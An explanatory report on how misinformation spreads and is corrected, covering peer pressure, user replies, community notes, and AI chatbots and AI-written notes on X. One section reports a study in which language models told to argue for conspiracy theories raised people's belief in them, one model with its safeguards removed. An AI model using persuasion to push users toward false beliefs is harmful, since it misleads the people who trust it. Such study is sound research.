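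People sometimes share a false story because their friends are sharing it. In *Tribalism and tribulations*, Lawson, Anand and Kakkar (2023) followed 51,537 pairs of Twitter users over two periods. When one user in a pair shared a false story and the other didn't, the two interacted less over time.

This alone doesn't prove that not sharing the stories pushed friends apart, because two friends who are drifting apart for other reasons will also share fewer of the same stories. The researchers added five experiments to address this. In one, participants picked six false stories they would consider sharing, then judged imaginary friends. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *The Social Costs of Not Sharing Fake News*, they were less keen to interact with friends who hadn't shared the stories than with those who had. It is easier to turn away from an imaginary friend than a real one, but the experiment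 and the Twitter records have different weaknesses, and both link not sharing to weaker ties.

People faced a greater social penalty for not sharing false news than for not sharing other content, including strongly partisan news. On Twitter, the penalty was also greater among conservatives than liberals, but the experiments didn't consistently show this difference.

The social penalties people expected also helped predict who would share false news, even after the researchers accounted for party loyalty and for how accurate people thought the story was. A correction can therefore change Ruth's belief and still leave her with a reason to share the story.

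One of the researchers suggests in INSEAD Knowledge that platforms could score users on how susceptible they are to pressure to conform, then send socially affirming messages to high scorers. Nobody seems to have tested this, and many users would object to being scored. A simpler idea, also untested, is to give people something accurate to share. If the election office made a card with the opening hours of each polling station, Ruth's neighbours could join the conversation about the vote without spreading the rumour.

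### Checking less in company

People also check fewer claims when they feel that others are present than when they feel alone. Jun, Meng and Johar showed this in eight experiments, reported in their 2017 paper *Perceived Social Presence Reduces Fact-Checking*. Columbia Business School, where the work was done, describes the claims as ones "whose veracity is ambiguous", so participants had a reason to check them. Participants checked less in company even though they were doing paid tasks that took effort.

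In the experiments, making people vigilant just before they evaluated a claim increased checking in social settings, according to the abstract reprinted in Bownds (2017). A general reminder at the start of the week would probably come too early to have this effect. In a group chat, a tool could show a "check this" link beside a claim and open the result outside the conversation, so Ruth could look up the polling station without the group knowing she had doubts.

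### Why people who know better stay quiet

For *A path forward on online misinformation mitigation based on current user behavior*, King, Phillips and Carley (2025) surveyed 1,010 Americans who used social media at least once a week. They asked respondents what they did when they saw misinformation and what others should do, with options ranging from no action to directly correcting the person. Respondents expected more effort from others than they reported making themselves. They also said they were more likely to step in when the misinformation came from a friend or relative than from an acquaintance or stranger.

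Since people tend to exaggerate their own good behaviour in surveys, the real gap may be wider. King and colleagues write that people might hold back because correcting others takes time, can damage a relationship or the corrector's own credibility, and can seem pointless when there is so much misinformation. They also cite research from Singapore, in which many young people avoided correcting others to keep the peace but corrected their own mistakes to protect their credibility.

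Some of this reluctance may rest on a misjudgement. In *User Correction of Misinformation on Social Media*, Gurgun, Arden-Close and colleagues (2025) questioned 250 social media users in Britain. Participants thought that challenging someone else would harm the relationship more than being challenged themselves would. They also thought that others were less likely than they were to benefit from a challenge. If most people think this way, they are holding back to protect others from something they wouldn't much mind themselves. However, people may also overestimate how well they would take a correction, in which case their fears about others are more accurate than their view of themselves.

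Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most people misread what most others think. The review *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?* gives the example of students who drink heavily because they wrongly believe their fellow students approve. One remedy is to publish the real norm. King, in *Understanding User Behavior in the Fight Against Social Media Misinformation*, reports that over 70% of Americans in both parties think people should actively counter misinformation from those close to them. A tool could show that figure to someone who is hesitating over a reply. The review cites a similar message that encouraged users to report misleading posts and told them how many others did so. This message increased reporting. The review also notes that norm messages about drinking, smoking and sex have had only small effects on behaviour.

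Even a small effect could be enough, because a group needs only one person to speak up. Suppose 20 members of Ruth's group know that the rumour is false, and each has a 5% chance of saying so. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one speaks up is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If each person's chance rises to 10%, the group's chance rises to 88%. These figures would be lower if people waited for someone else to go first.

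A designer can find out whether silence is the problem by asking members privately what they believe. If most of them know the school is open but nobody has said so in the group, another fact-check won't help much, because what they need is a reason to speak or someone to speak for them.

### What onlookers learn from a reply

A reply to a false post reaches both the post's author and everyone else who reads the thread. In *Observed Correction*, Bode and Vraga (2025) focus on the other readers. Drawing on eleven experiments, seven surveys and dozens of interviews, they argue that people understand a subject more accurately after seeing one user correct another in public.

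*The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, by Altay and colleagues, is less encouraging. The 3,000 participants saw nine real Facebook posts about Covid, six of them false. Some saw four of the false posts with a short reply from another user saying the claim was wrong. Others saw the same replies with a link to a fact-check, and a control group saw no replies.

| Country | Reduction in belief, reply only | Reduction in belief, reply with link |
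|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1.2% | 8.2% |
| Brazil | 5.7% | 6.9% |
| India | 5.0% | 10.8% |

Only the 10.8% figure was statistically significant. In the experiments that Martel and Rand combined, warning labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6%, so a stranger's reply seems to reduce belief much less than a label does, though the posts and participants were different. Few of the British participants believed the claims to begin with, which left little for a reply to correct.

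The link made no significant difference, even though its preview showed the fact-check's headline and the news organisation's name. But participants couldn't click the link, and a longer reply might have worked better.

The replies also had no detectable effect on posts that had no reply, whether those posts were true or false. This differs from the implied truth effect of warning labels. A plausible reason is that people expect a platform to label posts systematically but don't expect a stranger to check every post, so they infer nothing from a missing reply.

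Stöckel, Stöckli and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of the Crowd*, ran larger experiments in Germany, Italy and Britain and collected more than 170,000 ratings of posts on subjects such as Covid, climate change and 5G. Replies that corrected a false post usually lowered its accuracy rating by between 0.10 and 0.16 points on a four-point scale. In the experiment by Altay and colleagues, the reductions in Brazil and India were between 0.08 and 0.16 points, also on a four-point scale. The hopeful and the sceptical researchers have therefore measured effects of about the same size, though they describe them differently. Such effects were easier to distinguish from chance in the larger experiments.

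In the larger experiments, replies that wrongly called a true post false also reduced belief in it, by about as much as correct replies reduced belief in false posts. More likes, more replies or a link made no consistent difference in either case. Readers seem to respond to an objection without weighing it very carefully.

This matters because ordinary users write nearly all the corrections on social media. *Advances in AI for web integrity, equity, and well-being* describes an analysis of 8 million tweets about Covid, in which ordinary users wrote 96% of the messages countering misinformation. Two out of three of those messages were rude and offered no evidence. Adding evidence may not persuade many more onlookers, but finding it forces the corrector to check the correction. A tool that helps people write replies should therefore show them the evidence before it suggests any wording. Bode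 and Vraga similarly recommend that experts maintain a collection of evidence that users can easily find and quote.

### Showing people what their peers think

If people go along with their peers, showing them that most of their peers reject a claim might make a correction work better. Researchers tested this in three experiments, using claims that fit participants' existing views. Each experiment presented peer opinion differently, either alone or with a refutation, a message explaining why the claim is false.

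In the first experiment, a single figure for peer opinion reduced belief, but less than a refutation did. In the second, a verbal description of four different values had very little effect. In the third, a graph of 25 values reduced belief as much as the refutation did, and the two together worked best. No experiment compared the graph directly with the single figure, so the graph's advantage could come from other differences between the experiments. Another possible explanation is that 25 separate points look like 25 real people, while a single average is easy to dismiss.

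It only makes sense to state a norm that is helpful and true. If most of Ruth's group believes the rumour, a graph of the group's opinions would spread it further. The election office could survey a sample of voters from across the town about where Mill Road residents should vote, and publish the result if a large majority answer correctly. It should still include the refutation with the result, because a voter who only knows that others think the school is open can't tell whether they are right.

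### Corrections from someone the author knows

People usually ignore strangers who correct their posts. Martel, Mosleh and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online*, cite an earlier study in which 73% of corrections on Twitter got no response. They tested whether a slight social connection would help.

Researchers found Twitter users who had shared one of 11 political articles that the fact-checking site Snopes had rated false. They replied publicly from automated accounts that looked human, six posing as Democrats and six as Republicans. The replies politely questioned the article and linked to the fact-check. For a random half of the users, the account that corrected them had followed them and liked three of their tweets the day before. Of the 1,586 corrections, 1,456 were delivered.

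When a correction came from a user's own political side, this small gesture raised the probability of a response by 6.6 percentage points. But the probability of a hostile response rose by 5.2 points. The probability of a favourable response, such as liking the correction or deleting the tweet, rose by 1.4 points, which could have been random variation. Without the gesture, belonging to the same party made no detectable difference.

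Being followed by an opponent seems to have annoyed people. About 18% of the corrections sent to that group failed to arrive, compared with 4% to 6% in the other groups, probably because many users had blocked the account. The missing corrections make it hard to say how a connection with an opponent affects the response.

*Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online* also reports a survey experiment with 1,606 people that helps explain the result. Participants felt more obliged to answer someone who followed them, and equally so whether or not the message was a correction. A social connection therefore makes people more likely to reply to a correction, but they may well reply to argue with it.

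Even a hostile reply to a correction could start a conversation, as Martel and colleagues suggest, but people who have to argue for a position also read the evidence less fairly, as Little and Nunnari found with ballot propositions. A designer who counts replies to corrections as success may therefore favor a tool that starts arguments. The number of people who delete or amend their posts is a better measure.

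### What authors do after a public correction

Authors are more likely to delete a post when other people can see that it is wrong. *Can Crowdchecking Curb Misinformation?* (Gao, Zhang and Rui, 2025) compared posts whose community notes scored just above and just below the helpfulness threshold for being displayed on X. These posts should be much alike, except that the public can see only the notes above the threshold, so the comparison isolates the effect of displaying a note. This method is called regression discontinuity.

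The University of Rochester's *The most effective online fact-checkers?* describes a study of 264,600 posts from the months before and after the 2024 US election. Authors were 32% more likely to delete a post if it had a public note. The increase is relative, so if 10% of authors would have deleted their post without a note, about 13% would delete it with one. Authors with verified accounts were especially quick to delete, which fits the researchers' explanation that authors are protecting their reputations.

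Deletion stops the post from spreading, but it also removes the note, so someone who saw the post and returns later will find neither. A platform should therefore still alert people who saw the post before its author deleted it.

In *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking*, Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021) studied how being corrected affects what people post afterwards. In their Twitter experiment, automated accounts also replied politely to people who had shared one of 11 false articles. MIT News' *Does correcting online falsehoods make matters worse?* reports that in the next 24 hours, the news sources that corrected users retweeted were about 1% less accurate and over 1% more partisan, and the language in their retweets was about 3% more toxic. The tweets they wrote themselves didn't get worse.

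Rand, one of the researchers, thinks a public correction shifts people's attention from accuracy to embarrassment. People retweet with little thought, so this distraction could affect their retweets more than the tweets they compose. The effects were slightly larger when the corrector seemed to be from the user's own party, so hostility towards the other party is an unlikely cause. All these changes are small and cover a single day.

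Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, followed corrected users for much longer. They collected 11.9 million original posts by 19,854 X accounts from the four weeks before and after each correction. The corrections were community notes displayed between October 2022 and June 2024.

The researchers couldn't simply compare each author's posting before and after a note, because a note can only follow a post, so authors tend to be posting more than usual when they get one. The researchers instead used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in a similar group over the same period. The similar group was authors whose posts had attracted a proposed note that X never displayed.

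Suppose authors with a displayed note go from 50 posts a week to 56, a rise of 12%, while the comparison authors go from 50 to 55 over the same weeks, a rise of 10%. Most of the 12% would then have happened without the note, and the note's estimated effect is an increase of about 2% (1.12 / 1.10). This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same proportion if X had displayed no notes. Nobody can check that assumption directly, but it is more believable because the two groups followed similar trends in the weeks before the correction.

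On average, a first note changed the number of original posts by −0.1%, with a confidence interval from −2.7% to +2.6%. Later notes on the same author's posts had no detectable effect either. The researchers also had a language model rate how misleading each author's posts were in the four days before and after the note. The number of misleading posts rose by 3.8%, with a confidence interval from −0.7% to +8.4%. The rise could be due to chance, but any reduction is very likely too small to be useful.

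The effect varied between authors. After the note, the quarter of accounts whose earlier posts had been most misleading wrote 10.2% more posts than expected from the comparison group. The number of misleading posts they wrote was also 8.3% higher than expected, but this result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons. The misleading share of their posts didn't clearly change, so they seem to have posted more of the same kind of content.

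The clearest increase, 11.9%, was in misleading posts that were neither political nor highly toxic. These authors may have moved to subjects that attract fewer notes, or such posts may already have been common among them. All these figures call for some caution because X didn't assign the notes at random, a language model judged the posts, and the data leaves out accounts that X had suspended or users had deleted before collection.

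*From Labels to Behaviors* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that users posted less after crowdsourced fact-checkers labelled their posts, and that the effects depended on how popular the user was. Chuai and colleagues found no such reduction, and no sign that the number of followers mattered. A platform could settle the disagreement by randomly delaying some notes, at least for claims that do little harm.

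The other findings are easier to reconcile. Gao and colleagues measured what happened to the post that received the note, whereas Chuai and colleagues measured what the author wrote next. An author can delete an embarrassing post and keep posting the same way. Mosleh and colleagues found a decline only in retweets, which Chuai and colleagues didn't count, and both teams found no overall change in original posts. Public correction therefore seems to be a reasonable way to deal with a false post, but a poor way to improve what its author posts afterwards.

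### When to correct privately and when to correct publicly

None of these experiments compared a private message with a public correction of the same post, so the choice between them depends partly on judgement. A private message spares the author embarrassment, but it does nothing for people who have already seen the claim. A public correction reaches them, and concern for reputation gives the author a reason to delete the post. The harm Mosleh and colleagues found was about 1% to 3% for one day, which is worth accepting if hundreds of people are about to read a false claim about where to vote.

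The number of onlookers should therefore usually decide whether to correct someone publicly or privately. If only a few people have seen the post, a private message to the author is enough. Ruth could write to her friend, "I looked it up and Mill Road is open. Could you tell the group?" Posting a correction is better than quietly deleting the rumour, because the people who have read it need to know that it was false. It also lets the friend protect their own credibility, as the young people in Singapore did when they corrected themselves.

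If many people have seen the post or soon will, a private message should give the author a short deadline to act. When a post's hourly views halve every 12 hours, about 6% of the remaining views happen without a correction during a one-hour wait, and half do during a 12-hour wait. If a false claim about voting is circulating the day before an election, a platform shouldn't wait at all.

When the deadline passes, the public correction should be written for the onlookers. "Mill Road School is open for voting, and here is the official list" gives Ruth's neighbours what they need without mentioning her friend. A tool could also post the message under its own name or the election office's, so that no group member has to take the blame for it. Bode and Vraga ask platforms to protect people who correct others, and this would be one way to do it. But a message without Ruth's name wouldn't benefit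 from any trust her neighbours have in her, so she should be able to add it.

Authors who repeatedly post misleading claims need separate treatment, since another note is unlikely to change what they write. Chuai and colleagues suggest that platforms try additional measures for these accounts, with a right of appeal and protection against mistaken or coordinated corrections. To test these measures, a platform should track each author's misleading posts for at least four weeks and compare them with those of similar authors. If it counts only deleted posts, it will record a success even when an author deletes one false post and writes two more.

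## Using AI systems to write and argue corrections

Everyone who reads the election office's notice gets the same words. If Ruth objects that she saw a water company van outside the school, the notice doesn't address that. A chatbot might be able to, because its language model writes a new reply to whatever a person types.

This could ease several obstacles to correction. Ruth can tell the chatbot why she believes the rumour, and it can address her reasons instead of ones the office has guessed. She can ask again on the morning of the vote, when she has half forgotten the notice. She can also ask without revealing her doubts to the neighbourhood group.

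But Ruth has to start the conversation, and someone who is sure of a rumour has little reason to ask about it. A chatbot also doesn't change how popular the friend who posted the claim is. And it depends on what other people have published, so if nobody has explained the van, the chatbot can't either, and it may make up an explanation.

### Conversations about conspiracy theories

In the best-known study, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had a chatbot talk with people who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and why they believed it. The researchers had told the chatbot to answer those reasons persuasively but respectfully. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, put the drop in belief at 22%. The drop persisted at a follow-up two months later, whereas many ordinary corrections fade within weeks.

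Later work suggests that the chatbot persuades people mostly through the evidence it presents. Rani and colleagues recount that the effect disappeared when researchers told the chatbot to persuade people without presenting counterevidence, so a patient and attentive tone was evidently not enough.

Most other methods have much smaller effects. *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* (Dolan, 2026) describes a meta-analysis by Lukasz Stasielowicz of 56 samples with 27,996 people. The average effect on conspiracy beliefs was 0.16, and even that may be too high, because many of the studies were small or at high risk of bias. Methods worked better when they checked specific claims, offered another explanation of the events, and addressed the same belief that the questionnaire measured. Ridicule and general lessons in scepticism worked less well. A chatbot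 that responds to a person's own reasons naturally does what worked better in these studies.

In the first experiment in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot that argued against a conspiracy theory lowered belief by 12.1 points out of 100 (g = 1.06). That effect is more than six times the average in that meta-analysis, but the comparison overstates the chatbot's advantage. Each participant had named a theory they were unsure about, so starting beliefs clustered around 55, with a standard deviation of only about 11 points. If they had been spread twice as widely, the same 12-point drop would have given a g of 0.53.

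### When a model argues for the false claim

Those experiments mainly tested whether a model can spread false beliefs as well as it corrects them. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed their chosen theory with a model that researchers had told to argue for or against it. Fact-checking software classed 91% of the theories as false.

| Model | Change in belief after arguing for the theory | Change in belief after arguing against it |
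|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The models generally raised belief in a theory about as well as they lowered it. The exception was GPT-5.2, which usually argued against the theory the researchers told it to promote, and belief fell by 14.0 points. All these models have successors, so a designer should repeat the test on the model they plan to use.

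Instructing the model to use only accurate arguments cut the harm by roughly two-thirds and left its corrections about as effective as before. Some harm remained because the model could still select true facts that pointed to a false conclusion. A developer won't catch this selective use of facts by checking a chatbot's sentences one at a time.

User ratings are no better for detecting a misleading chatbot. In the first two experiments, participants thought the misleading chatbot gave stronger arguments and more new information than the correcting one. But across all four experiments, they rated the correcting chatbot slightly higher.

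After the first experiment, the researchers told the people who had heard the case for a theory that the chatbot had misled them. Another copy of the model then rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. This is encouraging, but these participants were corrected straight away, and few people get so thorough a correction. Someone misled by a chatbot at home will get none unless somebody finds the mistake. The researchers also asked directly about belief in the theory, which can miss the continued influence effect.

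The effect on sharing was much more one-sided. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it, though nobody published the posts. After the model argued against the theory, the proportion who would share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would share a post opposing it rose by 22.2 points. Arguing for the theory had much smaller effects. The difference appeared even among people whose beliefs hadn't moved towards the position the model argued for, perhaps because they worried about their reputation.

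Participants who trusted AI more shifted further in both directions, and their politics made no reliable difference. A chatbot may therefore be useful with audiences divided over fact-checkers, but it can also most easily mislead the people it helps most.

### Mistakes and dependence

A chatbot can also do harm by accident. In a 2024 experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, people who saw a language model's verdicts on news headlines believed true headlines less when the model labeled them false, and believed false headlines more when its verdict was uncertain.

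People may therefore take "I'm not sure" to mean that the model looked for a problem and found none, much as they may assume that an unlabelled post has passed a check. A better reply to Ruth would be "I can't find any report about a pipe, so check the official list before you go", with a link to the list.

A chatbot should correct its own mistakes. In Sen and Lee's *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), 120 people chatted with a bot called Drew, which made small talk and then stated a health myth, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, a third of them got a correction from Drew, a third from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry, and a third from a web page.

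All three corrections lowered belief in the myth equally. But people rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when it corrected itself, compared with 4.79 after the expert's correction and 4.76 after the web page. People who felt more connected to Drew changed their beliefs more, but only when Drew made the correction.

The researchers had planned both the error and the correction. In real use, the chatbot or the people who run it must first detect the error. Users who keep trusting a bot after every mistake may also end up trusting it more than they should.

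Even a chatbot that is always right may not teach people to judge claims for themselves. Rani and colleagues followed 67 people for a month. In each phase, participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot, then judged new ones alone. Accuracy rose by 21% on average with the chatbot's help, but accuracy on the new items was 15.3% lower in week 4 than at the start.

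The data supports the claim in the paper's title that the conversations "build no lasting discernment skills". The stronger conclusion, that using the chatbot erodes those skills, is less certain. The decline appeared in tests taken straight after a conversation, while people's unaided accuracy before the conversations didn't change significantly. Everyone used the chatbot, so there was no comparison group to show whether people had grown tired or lost interest. The 21% gain is also a best case, because the researchers had removed the six of the 55 news items that their system misjudged.

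### What people ask chatbots to check

On X, users can tag the platform's chatbot, Grok, under a post and ask whether it is true. According to the news site Indicator, Renault, Mosleh and Rand found 447,083 tweets that did this between March and September 2025. When they included other kinds of request and a second chatbot, Perplexity, they estimated almost 1.4 million requests, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. Many people are evidently willing to start the conversation themselves. But a tagged question is public, so it lacks the privacy that would help Ruth.

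People often ask chatbots about posts that turn out to be accurate. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 24,439 posts that Grok had answered questions about. Grok judged 40.0% true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, and declined to judge the rest. Some of those verdicts will be wrong, but much of the demand seems to be for confirmation, which warning labels and community notes rarely give. This is an advantage of chatbots, because people misjudge true news too.

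The share of false posts among those checked also affects how far users can rely on a verdict. Suppose a model misclassifies 5% of true posts and 5% of false ones, and people ask it about 1,000 posts, half of them false. It will label 500 posts false and be wrong about 25 of them. If a platform runs the same model on 1,000 ordinary posts, of which 50 are false, it will label about 95 posts false and be wrong about half of them. A model that is accurate enough to answer users' questions may therefore be far too unreliable to label a feed automatically.

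### How AI-written notes get onto X

An AI-written community note can correct a post for people who would never ask a chatbot about it. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposed the arrangement that X uses, in which people and language models both write notes but only people rate them. Several of its authors work on Community Notes at X.

Outsiders can run their own programs to write Community Notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the entry test, which uses a program's 50 latest trial notes. At least 95% must link to pages that load, and at least 98% must pass a filter for abuse. A separate model predicts whether raters will think the notes address the claim without giving an opinion. The test does not check whether the notes are accurate.

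After that, a program's daily limit depends on its hit rate, which is the share of its notes that X shows minus the share that raters find unhelpful. If X shows 14 of a program's last 100 notes and raters find 4 unhelpful, the hit rate is 10% and the program may write 50 notes a day. A hit rate of 20% raises the limit to 500.

The programs choose from posts that users have flagged, either by requesting a note or by asking Grok whether the post is true. In June 2026, the median post was about ten hours old in the most selective list and about three hours old in the broadest. Rating then adds a delay that faster writing can't make up for. Purnell (2026), in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, found that notes that got a verdict typically waited about six hours for it, whether a person or a model had written them. If a post's hourly views halve every 12 hours, a note that appears after nine hours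 is in time for 59% of the views, and one that appears after 16 hours is in time for 40%.

### Whether AI notes are better

Purnell's study for the R Street Institute, an American think tank, covers seven months from September 2025 and compares 31,464 AI notes with 392,451 human ones.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Shown on X | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Shown, among notes that got a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
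| Ratings used for each note shown | 304 | 908 |
| Unfavourable ratings that called the note unnecessary | 50.6% | 42.4% |
| Unfavourable ratings that called it argumentative or biased | 21.2% | 33.3% |
| Unfavourable ratings that called it incorrect | 31.9% | 31.6% |

The first two rows make AI notes look better than they probably are. AI writers only get posts that users have flagged, while people can write about any post, including ones that few raters will see. The second row also leaves out notes that stalled because only one political side liked them.

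In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) made a fairer comparison, between 1,614 notes their own program wrote over three months and 1,332 human notes on the same posts. This time X showed a smaller share of the AI notes, 13.1% against 18.0% of the human ones. But the program had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so on posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first. The human notes also collected more ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes did slightly better, with an average helpfulness of 0.21 against 0.18. Their advantage was largest among politically moderate raters.

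Both studies measure approval rather than accuracy. Li, De and colleagues warned that a model trained to win approval might learn to write convincing notes that are wrong. Raters do catch some errors. The Columbia Journalism Review found a note that treated Donald Trump's presidency as having ended in 2021, and raters kept it from appearing. The bot that misdated the Boston protest video eventually posted a correction with a screenshot of its mistaken note.

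### Building a note writer, and who runs the biggest ones

*I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a program that watches for requests about US elections, searches for evidence and drafts notes. Several models check one another's work, and DiResta approves each note before it goes to raters.

Finding evidence proved harder than writing corrections. State and local government websites often block automated visitors, and the bot may not be able to read an official's statement on Facebook or X. It may have to wait for a journalist to repeat what the official has already published. New rumours are even harder to check, because someone has to find out what happened, and election officials are busiest on the day such rumours spread. The election office in Ruth's town could help by letting software read its list of polling stations and putting a dated statement about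 Mill Road School on the same page.

Good evidence doesn't guarantee that X will show a note, and adding more writers can't resolve disagreement among raters. DiResta reported in June 2026 that the rumour about Spencer Pratt's vote count attracted fifty notes, and that X showed none of them.

Until recently, few people knew who was writing most of the AI notes. In May 2026, Indicator found that eight AI accounts had written 50.3% of the notes visible on X that month, and attributed the trend to a small group of hobbyists and researchers. In October, DiResta (2026) reported in *Briefing* that X itself ran the most productive accounts. Six of them, all using a program called the Community Writer, had written more than 90% of AI notes in September and 55% of all notes that raters found helpful.

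Their success seems to come mainly from volume. In June, the program produced about 240,000 drafts. Roughly 40,000 passed its own filters and went to raters, and X showed about 3,600. The program also deletes notes that get poor early ratings, sometimes after only three, which saves raters' time but makes its success rate look higher. Counting the deleted notes, DiResta put that rate at about 9%, similar to other leading bots and below some of the most prolific human writers.

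Miller and colleagues, who built the program, point out that it is subject to the same entry test and limits as any other, and that its code is public. They also found that in June it used 22% of raters' work but produced 52% of the notes shown. DiResta replies that outsiders must pay to search X for evidence, while X's engineers can do it for free.

X designed Community Notes so that the company wouldn't decide what counts as misinformation, but its note-writing program now gives it a large influence over which posts get corrected. Raters can reject the program's notes, but they can't approve a note that nobody has written. Human writers are still a partial safeguard, since 30% of the posts with a displayed note in June had received no AI note.

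### Choosing between a conversation and a note

A note works better when many people are seeing a post and a sentence or two can correct it, while a conversation works better for someone who has read the correction and still has an objection. A platform could offer both. On the Mill Road post, a note could say that the school is open, link to the official list and include a button for questions. Ruth could then ask about the van without writing in the group.

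When nobody has published evidence, neither will work well. The tool should show people what it couldn't find and pass the question to someone who can ring the school. For claims that could cause people to lose their vote, a person should also approve each note before it goes out, as DiResta does.

To find errors, a developer needs records of what the tool did:

| What to record | What it can reveal |
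|---|---|
| The claim, the verdict and the time | Verdicts that later events made wrong |
| Each source, with the passage the model used | Invented or misread evidence |
| The version of the model and its instructions | Mistakes that began with an update |
| Every refusal or "unsure" answer, with the reason | Subjects on which the tool can't find evidence |

Mahadevan's *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check* reports counts of the reasons one note-writing bot gives for declining to write a note. In some cases, the bot found a fact-check on a related topic that didn't rate the claim itself. In others, the model rated the evidence as too weak. The bot also rejects any draft containing a web address that the model generated itself, because it may cite only addresses returned by a real search.

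People should regularly check a random sample of verdicts, with separate samples for "true" and "false". If about 5% of verdicts are wrong, a sample of 400 will estimate the error rate to within about two percentage points. They should also read some whole conversations, because a chatbot can mislead even when each sentence is accurate.

When a serious mistake is found in what the chatbot told people, the developer has to be able to reach those who received it. For a limited time after each conversation, the tool should be able to reopen it so that the chatbot can post the correction there. These conversations reveal what people believe, so the developer should store them separately from users' names and delete them once that time is up.
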